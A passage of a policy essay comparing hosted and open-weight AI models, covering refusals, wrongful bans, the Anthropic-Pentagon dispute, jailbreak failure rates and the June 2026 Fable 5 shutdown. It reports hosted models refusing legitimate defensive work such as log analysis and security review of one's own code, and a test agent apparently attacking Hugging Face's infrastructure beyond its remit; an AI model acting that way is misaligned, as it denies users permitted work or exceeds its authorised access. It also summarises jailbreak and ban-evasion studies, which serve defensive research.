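Existing test scores are a poor guide to *r*. AISI puts open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking, but the same lag could mean an *r* near 1 for phishing emails, which older models already write well, and a much lower *r* for finding new flaws in well-tested software. High scores also don't translate directly into harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions the argument that GPT-5.5 launched without catastrophe despite matching Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests.

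## The case against making hosts the gatekeepers

Saxe complains that tight restrictions don't stop attackers. Other critics would object even if they did, because a host that can reliably refuse requests, ban customers and withdraw a model has this power over all its users, nearly all of whom are honest. When enforcement is imperfect, someone whom a host wrongly blocks can usually find a way around it. Perfect enforcement would remove that option, so every wrong decision would do more harm.

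Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who co-founded the online-course company Coursera, bases this case mostly on refusals. Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu, who write the newsletters Interconnects and Interconnected, worry more about market power, while Gomes worries more about countries that depend on foreign clouds. All of them want open-weight models to stay available alongside hosted ones, so that nobody has to rely on a host's judgement.

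### Refusals that stop defenders

Ng's main example in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) is an attack on Hugging Face, whose website is the usual place to share open-weight models. Ng recounts that OpenAI researchers who were testing one of their systems let its agent attack Hugging Face's infrastructure, apparently by accident. The agent carried out tens of thousands of automated actions and got into some datasets and credentials.

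Hugging Face gave its logs of the attack to a commercially hosted model to work out what had happened, but the model refused on safety grounds. Hugging Face then analysed the logs with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines.

Logs of an attack are full of the attacker's commands, so a filter that checks only the text could easily misclassify an investigation as a break-in. This may be why the model refused. Anthropic classifies log analysis as benign in its categories for Fable 5. Ng doesn't name the model that refused, so it's unclear whether Hugging Face ran into a deliberate rule or an error, though the difference hardly matters to the victim during an attack.

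Supporters of hosting can reply that vetted access solves this, because a host that had approved Hugging Face beforehand could have let the request through. That works well for security firms, which know they will need such help, but less well for a company that has just discovered an intruder in its network. Anthropic aims to decide on applications to its lowest tier within two days, and even that would be a long wait for such a company.

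With GLM-5.2, no logs, credentials or attacker data had to leave the company. Hugging Face saw this as another advantage, and vetting can't match it either. A firm that has just lost passwords to one AI developer's agent has some reason not to send its remaining passwords to another developer.

Ng later had a similar experience, described in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026). Ng's team wanted a security review of OpenWorker, its own open-source program for AI agents. The team tried Claude Code, running Fable 5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex mapped out possible attacks and then refused to go further, while Claude Code tried to hand the job to a weaker model. The team finished the review with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

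Ng writes that refusing to help people find flaws in their own code has no security benefit. But OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could submit the same files and claim to have written them.

In this case the block probably protected very little, since an attacker could have downloaded the same two open-weight models. By the same reasoning, it didn't hinder Ng much either. Ng doesn't report how many flaws the open-weight models found, or whether Fable 5 would have found more. A block hinders both attackers and defenders most in work that only the best hosted models can do.

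Ng argues more broadly that nobody can make a hammer safe, so it is better to make sure people use it responsibly. Ng still accepts refusals for clearly criminal requests and for instructions on self-harm. The hammer argument is a reasonable complaint about refusals that ignore who is asking, but a poor argument against hosting. A hammer maker can't see how people use the hammer, whereas a host can see how people use its model, and policing use instead of the tool requires someone who can see it.

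Ng also accuses leading AI companies of stoking fear so that governments will hinder their open-weight competitors. The companies do have an incentive to do this, and Ng, who publishes an open-source agent, has the opposite incentive. Whether a particular block prevents harm doesn't depend on either motive.

### A company locked out for 15 hours

On Friday 17 April 2026, Anthropic cut off Belo, a company with more than 60 Claude accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), an apparently automated email cited a breach of the usage policy without explaining which rule was broken or how, and offered only a web form for appeals. Employees lost the conversation histories and integrations they relied on daily. Belo's chief executive, Patricio Molina, complained on X, and the accounts were restored after 15 hours. The only apparent explanation was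 a false positive.

It isn't clear whether the appeal or the publicity got the accounts back. Other users claimed they had been submitting the same form for months with no result. Some of them may have deserved their bans, but a small firm without an audience on X can't know how long its appeal would take.

Wrongful bans are hard to avoid when offenders are rare. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to criminals. Its detection system catches 90 of the criminals and wrongly flags one in every thousand honest accounts. It therefore flags about 1,000 honest accounts, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts are innocent. Staff could check each case before banning anyone, but a real attacker would keep working while they did.

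A better appeals process would fix much of this cheaply. A host could tell the customer which rule it thinks someone broke, suspend only the account that set off the alarm, and have a person answer appeals within hours. Google Cloud usually gives business customers 24 hours to correct a breach, which suggests that large providers can give some warning. Hosts have some excuse for being vague with individuals they know nothing about, since too much explanation would teach offenders what to avoid next time, but they have less excuse with a company of 60 people.

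Commenters advised Molina to keep a second AI service running. Competition between hosts lets a company that loses one provider move its work to another, if it has prepared, but it lets a banned criminal do the same. Hosts could prevent this by sharing the names of the people they ban, but then a company like Belo, wrongly banned by one host, would be shut out by all the others too. It is hard to see how competition could help wrongly banned customers without also helping criminals, unless the hosts that share names also share a good appeals process.

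Belo would have avoided the ban by self-hosting. But Tom's Hardware pointed out that self-hosting requires running one's own infrastructure, and it considered Claude well ahead of the alternatives for programming and automation. It added that a cloud company or a login service could have shut Belo down in much the same way.

### Dependence on a few companies and countries

The host would still control any vetting and appeals. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) call Anthropic and OpenAI a "duopoly" that is rapidly concentrating power. They describe open-weight models as "the only counterweight" for startups, universities and businesses, much as the free operating system Linux once was to Windows. They wrote in June 2026, a week after the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, and they feared that restrictions on open-weight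 models would come next.

Lambert and Xu's best example is Fable 5, which launched with a hidden restriction on AI research that hindered possible competitors. Anthropic quickly ended the secrecy, which supporters of hosting can take as a sign that customers with alternatives keep a host honest. Lambert and Xu could answer that customers have alternatives in large part because of open-weight models.

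"Duopoly" is an exaggeration, since Google and others also sell advanced models. Lambert and Xu are also too quick to apply to models the old argument that open software is safer because many people can inspect it. Engineers can't find flaws in billions of weights by reading them, as they can with source code, although they can retrain a model to remove behavior they dislike, including its refusals. Lambert and Xu concede that the security effects of the most capable open models are worth monitoring, and Lambert later revised part of this position.

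The problem looks worse outside the United States and China. Gomes cites a count in which only 39 countries had public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that anyone can rent from), and only 30 of those countries offered the chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large clusters of such chips, and China has about 15%. Organisations elsewhere often have to choose between running a limited model on ordinary servers and sending their data to a foreign company. They have no say if that company changes its rules or its government orders it to stop serving them.

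Whoever provides a model can withdraw access to it, however cheap that access becomes. Gomes reports that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, but users of a hosted model still depend on its provider. Downloading the weights removes that dependence for as long as the model remains good enough.

To govern open-weight models, Gomes proposes chips that can prove what software they are running, limits on computing power for work that lacks such proof, and an international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This would take decisions away from a few companies, but somebody would still have to decide which work the chips may run. Countries with little say over AI companies might not have much more say over the new body.

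### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The US military has less to fear from a supplier than almost any other customer, yet it objected to Anthropic's rules more fiercely than anyone else. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of it undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used special models, called Claude Gov, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The terms of use for these models were looser than those for the public and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

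In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

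On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with labelling it a supply chain risk. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

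The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the department soon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. But on 4 March Under Secretary Emil Michael, one of the department's negotiators, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

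Michael had some grounds for fearing a private veto. In a court declaration, he described a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. People running a military operation would not want to have to make that call. But Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic had wanted a say in operations, and the remark seems to have been an offer to relax the rule in particular cases.

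The department also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January 2026 one to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use, and nobody identified any step Anthropic took to stop it.

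### Whether Anthropic could alter or disable Claude

The department's whole case for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Anthropic answered with sworn statements from two senior staff, which the government did not rebut. The staff said that Anthropic's only role is to supply the model to the department or a contractor. Once installed, the model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask. A new version of Claude has to replace the old one completely, unlike an update to conventional software, and the department and the cloud companies test it first. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the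 monitor can't block anything.

The two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't check whether the department complied. The case is weaker evidence about hosts than it looks, because Anthropic wasn't the host.

By the time Lin ruled, the government no longer defended the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, and argued instead that the company might secretly change a future version before delivering it. Lawfare summarised the worry as undisclosed guardrails that would enforce Anthropic's "private view of morality" and might endanger soldiers and civilians. Lin replied that the department tests every version and decides when to install it, and had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such a change. Many other suppliers of military software could also try to change their products secretly.

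The appeals court in Washington gave much more weight to the point about future versions. Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic told the court there was no back door or kill switch, the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had several times stopped it from doing tasks for government users.

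Lin's order describes one such refusal. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a refusal in the weights can hinder a government without anyone intervening at the time, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic would hide one in a model for the military.

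The appeals court's majority feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon could avoid the risk of later changes by keeping a version it had already tested, but it would then fall behind anyone using newer models. So even a developer that hands over its weights keeps some influence over a customer that wants the next model.

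### Why both rulings can stand

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the decisions in two courts. On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims. On 25 September, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled against it 2–1 in case No. 26-1049.

| | Lin's court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
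| Risk the law covers | "An adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Does open insistence on contract terms count? | No, the law concerns covert acts and hacks | It can, because motive doesn't matter |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
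| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | One afterwards was enough |

Anthropic itself told the appeals court in its brief (2026) that the two designations rested on different laws. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review exclusions under the 2018 law, so Lin couldn't rule on the exclusion under that law. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

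The government can obey both rulings. Claude stays out of the department's supply chain, including its contractors' work for the department. Lin's ruling removes the wider punishment, so contractors can do unrelated business with Anthropic. Most of the civilian agencies that Anthropic sued also can't use Trump's order as a reason to shun the company. Lin noted that the department was free to choose another supplier instead of buying Claude.

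The two courts' reasons are harder to reconcile than their results. Both courts considered the same few weeks of events but reached opposite conclusions about why the government acted and whether it could act before hearing from Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit had already been cautious in April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing financial harm to "a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during an active conflict.

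In a September dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the 2018 law covers only deliberate deception, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms, because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026), the industry association CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, also complained of greater uncertainty for contractors.

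On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling conflicts with Lin's and gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

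### Who should write the rules

Shevlane's answer to worries about the power of AI companies was that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. The Pentagon dispute is a hard test of that answer, because an elected government tried to set the rule and wanted the supplier to have no rules of its own beyond the law.

Democratic accountability is a serious argument against making hosts the gatekeepers. The appeals court's majority held that the President and the Secretary of War must balance the risks of military AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues on behalf of the America First Policy Institute that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president but have no such power over Amodei, even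 if they prefer his rules.

But an "any lawful use" standard protects people only as far as the law does, and Anthropic kept its restriction on surveillance partly because it thought the law was out of date. Lin also found that officials had punished the company for saying so publicly. Letting the government set the rules would shift concentrated power to the government rather than disperse it. A government that can dictate terms to a few hosts can affect all their customers at once, which gives the critics another reason to want models that don't depend on a host.

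Open-weight models wouldn't resolve Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons, though. The Pentagon can run one without agreeing to a supplier's terms, which leaves no company in a position to object to either use. Removing the gatekeeper may most benefit those who already have the most chips. A law against either use would at least bind the Pentagon whichever model it ran, provided someone could find out what the Pentagon was doing.

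## How well refusals, bans and shutdowns hold on hosted models

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed that a host can shut down a whole model within hours but struggles to block one group of people. Refusals are less certain still, because even good safeguards sometimes fail, so the important measure is how often they fail.

### How often safeguards fail

By the end of 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had got past the safeguards of every AI system it had tested, though doing so was taking longer. Its testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over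 six months. Davies attributed the increase to the companies' engineering work, because more capable models weren't much harder to jailbreak than less capable ones.

Several testers published detailed results in 2026, but they counted different things. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four hosted models in July for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. They tried 1,000 jailbreaks assembled at random by software and 500 designed by experts, on requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted only universal jailbreaks, meaning those that worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these fields.

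*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) counted individual harmful answers instead. Franco tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests, using two automated jailbreak methods on each request, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a safeguard failure if at least four of five AI models from different companies rated the answer harmful.

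In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported the share of cybersecurity jailbreak attempts that two of its models refused in its own tests. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use the model alone, without the classifiers that run in normal service.

| Tester | Model | Attempts | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | 1,000 random and 500 expert jailbreaks | No universal jailbreak |
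| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | No universal jailbreak |
| | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same | 18 random and 231 expert jailbreaks were universal |
| | xAI's Grok 4.5 | Same | 63 random and 385 expert jailbreaks were universal |
| Franco | Claude Fable 5 | 15,652 | 426 harmful answers (2.7%) |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15,652 | 902 harmful answers (5.8%) |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15,652 | 1,282 harmful answers (8.2%) |
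| OpenAI, the developer | GPT-5.6 Sol, model alone | OpenAI's own set | 41% not refused |
| | GPT-6 Astra, model alone | OpenAI's own set | 8.5% not refused |

Fable 5 gave hundreds of harmful answers in one test, while testers found no universal jailbreak in the other. These results are compatible because a jailbreak that works one time in forty is too unreliable to be universal, but thousands of such attempts will still produce some harmful answers.

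The 2.7% also covers much more than catastrophic misuse, since Franco's ten categories include insults, copyright infringement and medical advice. On requests about ransomware or writing exploits, both Fable models had a failure rate near zero, whereas Opus 4.8 failed in 9.2% of all cybersecurity attempts. Judging by this test, someone who asked Fable for a program to encrypt a hospital's files would very probably not get one.

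The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol seem to differ even more. On its own, the model refused only 59% of OpenAI's jailbreak attempts, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the hosted service. Part of the gap comes from OpenAI's use of prompts designed to beat its earlier models. The hosted service's classifiers probably explain some of it too. If so, much of the protection comes from layers that a provider can maintain only while it runs the model.

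OpenAI's figure for Astra may overstate how well the model resists attacks. The company trained Astra to resist automated attackers, and only half the prompts in the system card's fixed tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training. The improvement still seems real, because Astra also did better than earlier models against unfamiliar attackers that adapted to its answers.

### What a clean result leaves open

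FAR.AI's building blocks can form more than 100 million different jailbreaks. A random sample of 1,000 contained no universal jailbreak, so we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of them are universal, which could still be 300,000. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the model's answers, the kind that did best in Franco's study. Fixed attempts almost never worked in that study, with 17 successes in 46,956 attempts against Fable 5.

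A more practical measure is how much work an attacker has to do. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, compared with $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for Grok 4.5. These estimates assume that the attacker already has the toolkit and searches at random. Experts did far better than random search against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, and 77% of their jailbreaks were universal against Grok 4.5.

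A newer model can be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. Grok 4.5 resisted the biology jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but random search found a larger number of universal jailbreaks for it overall. Franco found Fable 5.1 easier to break than Fable 5, although a newer AI model carried out the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the difference. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is consistent with Franco's finding, since "critical" is the top level of Anthropic's scale and most of the answers Franco counted would presumably score much lower.

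Failure rates also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes an experiment in which attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, succeeded 40% of the time by a technical measure. But none of the model's answers contained harmful material that anyone could act on. In some, it reinterpreted the request harmlessly, and in others it identified the jailbreak and refused. The technical rate for GPT-4o was 61%, and 46% of attacks on it produced real harm by the researchers' definition. The technical rates alone make the two models look much more alike than they were.

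Frontier models disagree about which answers are harmful. One of Franco's five judge models labeled 20% of the disputed answers harmful, while the other four labeled between 58% and 67% harmful. Requiring four of the five votes prevents one lenient or strict model from deciding the result, but a different panel would have produced different percentages.

Better safeguards can also make a model less useful to honest users. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous prompts, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it answered slightly fewer of the harmless ones, 97.8% compared with 98.9%. In Franco's study, Fable 5 gave no response to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When the two models did respond, the more persistent of Franco's methods succeeded against both at almost the same rate, about 10%. Much of Fable 5's advantage against that method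 therefore came from how often it gave no response.

An attacker doesn't have to beat the best safeguards if another hosted model will comply. Someone whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5 before going to the trouble of self-hosting. Enforcement may therefore move misuse to other hosted models first, rather than straight to open-weight models as critics say. The second host can still keep logs, close accounts and copy its competitors' defences. Timm and colleagues say that every weakness they found has a known remedy already in use at another company.

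### Repeated attempts

A low failure rate protects a host only if people can't keep trying. Suppose each attempt has an independent 2.7% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

1 − (1 − 0.027)ⁿ

which gives about 13% after five attempts and 50% after 25. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that firmly refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again. Each of Franco's attempts could also include several rounds of rewriting. Still, the calculation shows why a host that does nothing about repeated attempts gives up much of the benefit of a good classifier.

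OpenAI, however, says it worries less about a single dangerous answer in biology because a would-be weapon maker would probably need tailored help at many stages. This reasoning is sound for long projects, where the host has many chances to notice a pattern, but weaker when one piece of code is enough to do harm. Franco also found that successful attacks usually needed only one or two rounds of adjustment, so a host that waits for a long run of suspicious requests may act too late.

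### What a ban takes away

Someone who loses an account may be able to open another. In the example above, a host that banned people after five failed attempts would stop most of them on their first account. But someone who came back under four new names would have 25 attempts in all and an even chance of succeeding. How well a ban works therefore depends on how well the host's identity checks stop banned people from returning.

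OpenAI's system card describes refusals, blocks and bans as ways to create "meaningful friction" for people seeking dangerous biological knowledge. The card also notes that users can spread the steps of a harmful project, each permissible on its own, across several accounts and products.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since it began publishing threat reports in February 2024. This is evidence that the company investigates and bans people, but the count leaves out any networks it missed. Return rates are also hard to measure, because providers normally ban the returning users they recognise and can't count the rest.

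OpenAI's June 2025 report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up with temporary email addresses and abandoned each account after a single conversation. The bans barely hindered the developer, who had already finished with each account by the time OpenAI closed it. The investigation was still useful because OpenAI could recognise the pattern and share what it learned with other companies.

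Bans can also come too late to prevent harm. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. That is quick for such an investigation, but some organisations had already been breached.

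### Accounts by the thousand

In the largest published case of ban evasion, Anthropic in February 2026 accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Many honest customers would exceed that average, so the scale of the operation would have been hard to see from any one account.

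According to Anthropic, the developers went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic competes with all three developers and has an interest in portraying them as thieves, though it had to admit that its account checks had failed on a large scale.

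Anthropic already barred customers in China. In September 2025 it extended the rule to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. A Chinese company's majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore now breaks the rules if it signs up under its own name. But Anthropic can enforce this only if it knows who owns its customers, and an email address and a payment card don't show that. The rule will work best against large, law-abiding companies, which have reputations to protect and owners that anyone can look up, and much less well against buyers who go through a reseller.

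An access key is a string of characters that lets a customer's software use the customer's account, and anyone who obtains it can send requests at the customer's expense. Banning the account behind a stolen key punishes the victim, so the host has to cancel the key instead, and the thief can look for another. In a lawsuit it made public in January 2025, Microsoft said a group had collected exposed keys belonging to paying customers, used them to reach its hosted OpenAI models and sold the access to others. Microsoft later named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

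Stricter identity checks would help, because a government ID and a live selfie, which Anthropic may require from individual security workers, are harder to replace than a temporary email address. But asking every user for them would put off many honest customers, and they don't help once someone else has taken over the account. OpenAI lists compromised accounts of trusted users among the threats it plans for.

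A host can also restrict an account without closing it. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests, and the company's monitoring uses more of the user's earlier activity. This is fairer than a ban when the evidence against the user is weak, but as with a ban, the user can escape it by opening a new account.

### The order of 12 June

A government can ask a host to exclude far more people than any threat report covers. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5 for a small group of partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had notified the government several times beforehand and that the government had not objected.

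On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials about the jailbreak its researchers had found. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter personally (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m. Washington time, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat" that it didn't explain. Anthropic didn't take them down. It received the formal order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, written that night.

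The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central demand, that Anthropic get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving access to any "foreign person" anywhere. The letter also covered "deemed exports", which in American export law means giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to give access to an engineer from India working at its office.

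Anthropic decided to disable both models for everyone. Amazon ran copies of them for its own cloud customers, so Anthropic had to ask Amazon for help. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves the AWS notice telling customers that Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access for "all users in all regions". AWS posted the notice at 9:26 p.m. Washington time, about four hours after the letter arrived, and Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models kept running.

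Nolan calls it the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Anthropic said the model had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### Why the government acted

Both sides agree that the Amazon report led to the order but disagree about whether the report justified it. Anthropic called the jailbreak minor and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

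David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave a different account, saying that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access. Anthropic's later classifier showed that a fix was possible, though 90 minutes would hardly have been enough time to make one.

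The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If true, this would help explain the urgency. But Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned it in their conversations. Without more evidence, the Amazon report remains the best-supported explanation for the timing.

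The government doesn't seem to have examined the question widely before issuing the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). Researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the fix. Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

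### Why Anthropic couldn't exclude only foreigners

Anthropic could already block countries using information such as a customer's location, which is how it kept Claude out of China, at least officially. Nationality is much harder to establish. A French citizen in Chicago and an American in the next office may have the same employer, network and payment details, so Anthropic could tell them apart only by their identity documents. The order took effect immediately, which left no time to collect those documents.

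Business customers made the task even harder. When a bank buys access to Claude for its employees, the bank knows their nationalities but Anthropic usually doesn't. If the bank buys through Amazon, there is another company between Anthropic and the users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls that check users' nationality.

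With months to prepare, Anthropic could perhaps have required such checks and kept the models available to Americans. It would still have had to trust many customers to carry them out, and some foreigners would have got in through stolen or borrowed accounts. A nationality rule would probably have the same weakness as the ban on Chinese-owned companies, because many customers who lied would get past it.

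The blanket shutdown had no such gaps, but it cut off the people the government wanted to have the technology. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that it hampered legitimate defensive work, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Several European politicians concluded that countries should have AI that a foreign government can't switch off.

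The shutdown removed Fable 5 almost completely but did little to remove the specific ability that had prompted it. Users kept whatever code and answers they had obtained during the model's three days of availability, and they could turn to other models for the abilities that had alarmed the government. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, reproduced Amazon's findings.

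### How access came back

On 26 June the government began restoring access by approving Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, which Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). A host can admit a hundred known organisations much more easily than it can find every foreigner among its customers, because anyone not on the list stays out by default.

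On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, so Anthropic never had to solve the nationality problem. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day, nearly 19 days after users had lost it, and Anthropic promised to restore it on the other companies' clouds as quickly as possible.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and report them, tell the government about malicious use, and work with it on how to release current and future models. Anthropic also announced that it would give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security and to those models' safeguards, and it promised staff and computing power for the tests. The settlement emphasized finding weaknesses before release, when a delay doesn't take anything away from existing users.

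Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. The June order came with little in the way of clear rules or technical evidence, and the settlement didn't create a permanent process. Bove notes that investors still had to consider the risk that the government could turn off Anthropic's models again.

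An administration official told Axios that any future model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government first. The government also restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

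## What a cloud operator can see and stop on rented machines

A cloud operator that rents out bare machines usually doesn't see the requests sent to models running on them, unlike a company that hosts a model itself. The operator can close any account, but it has little evidence for deciding which ones to close.

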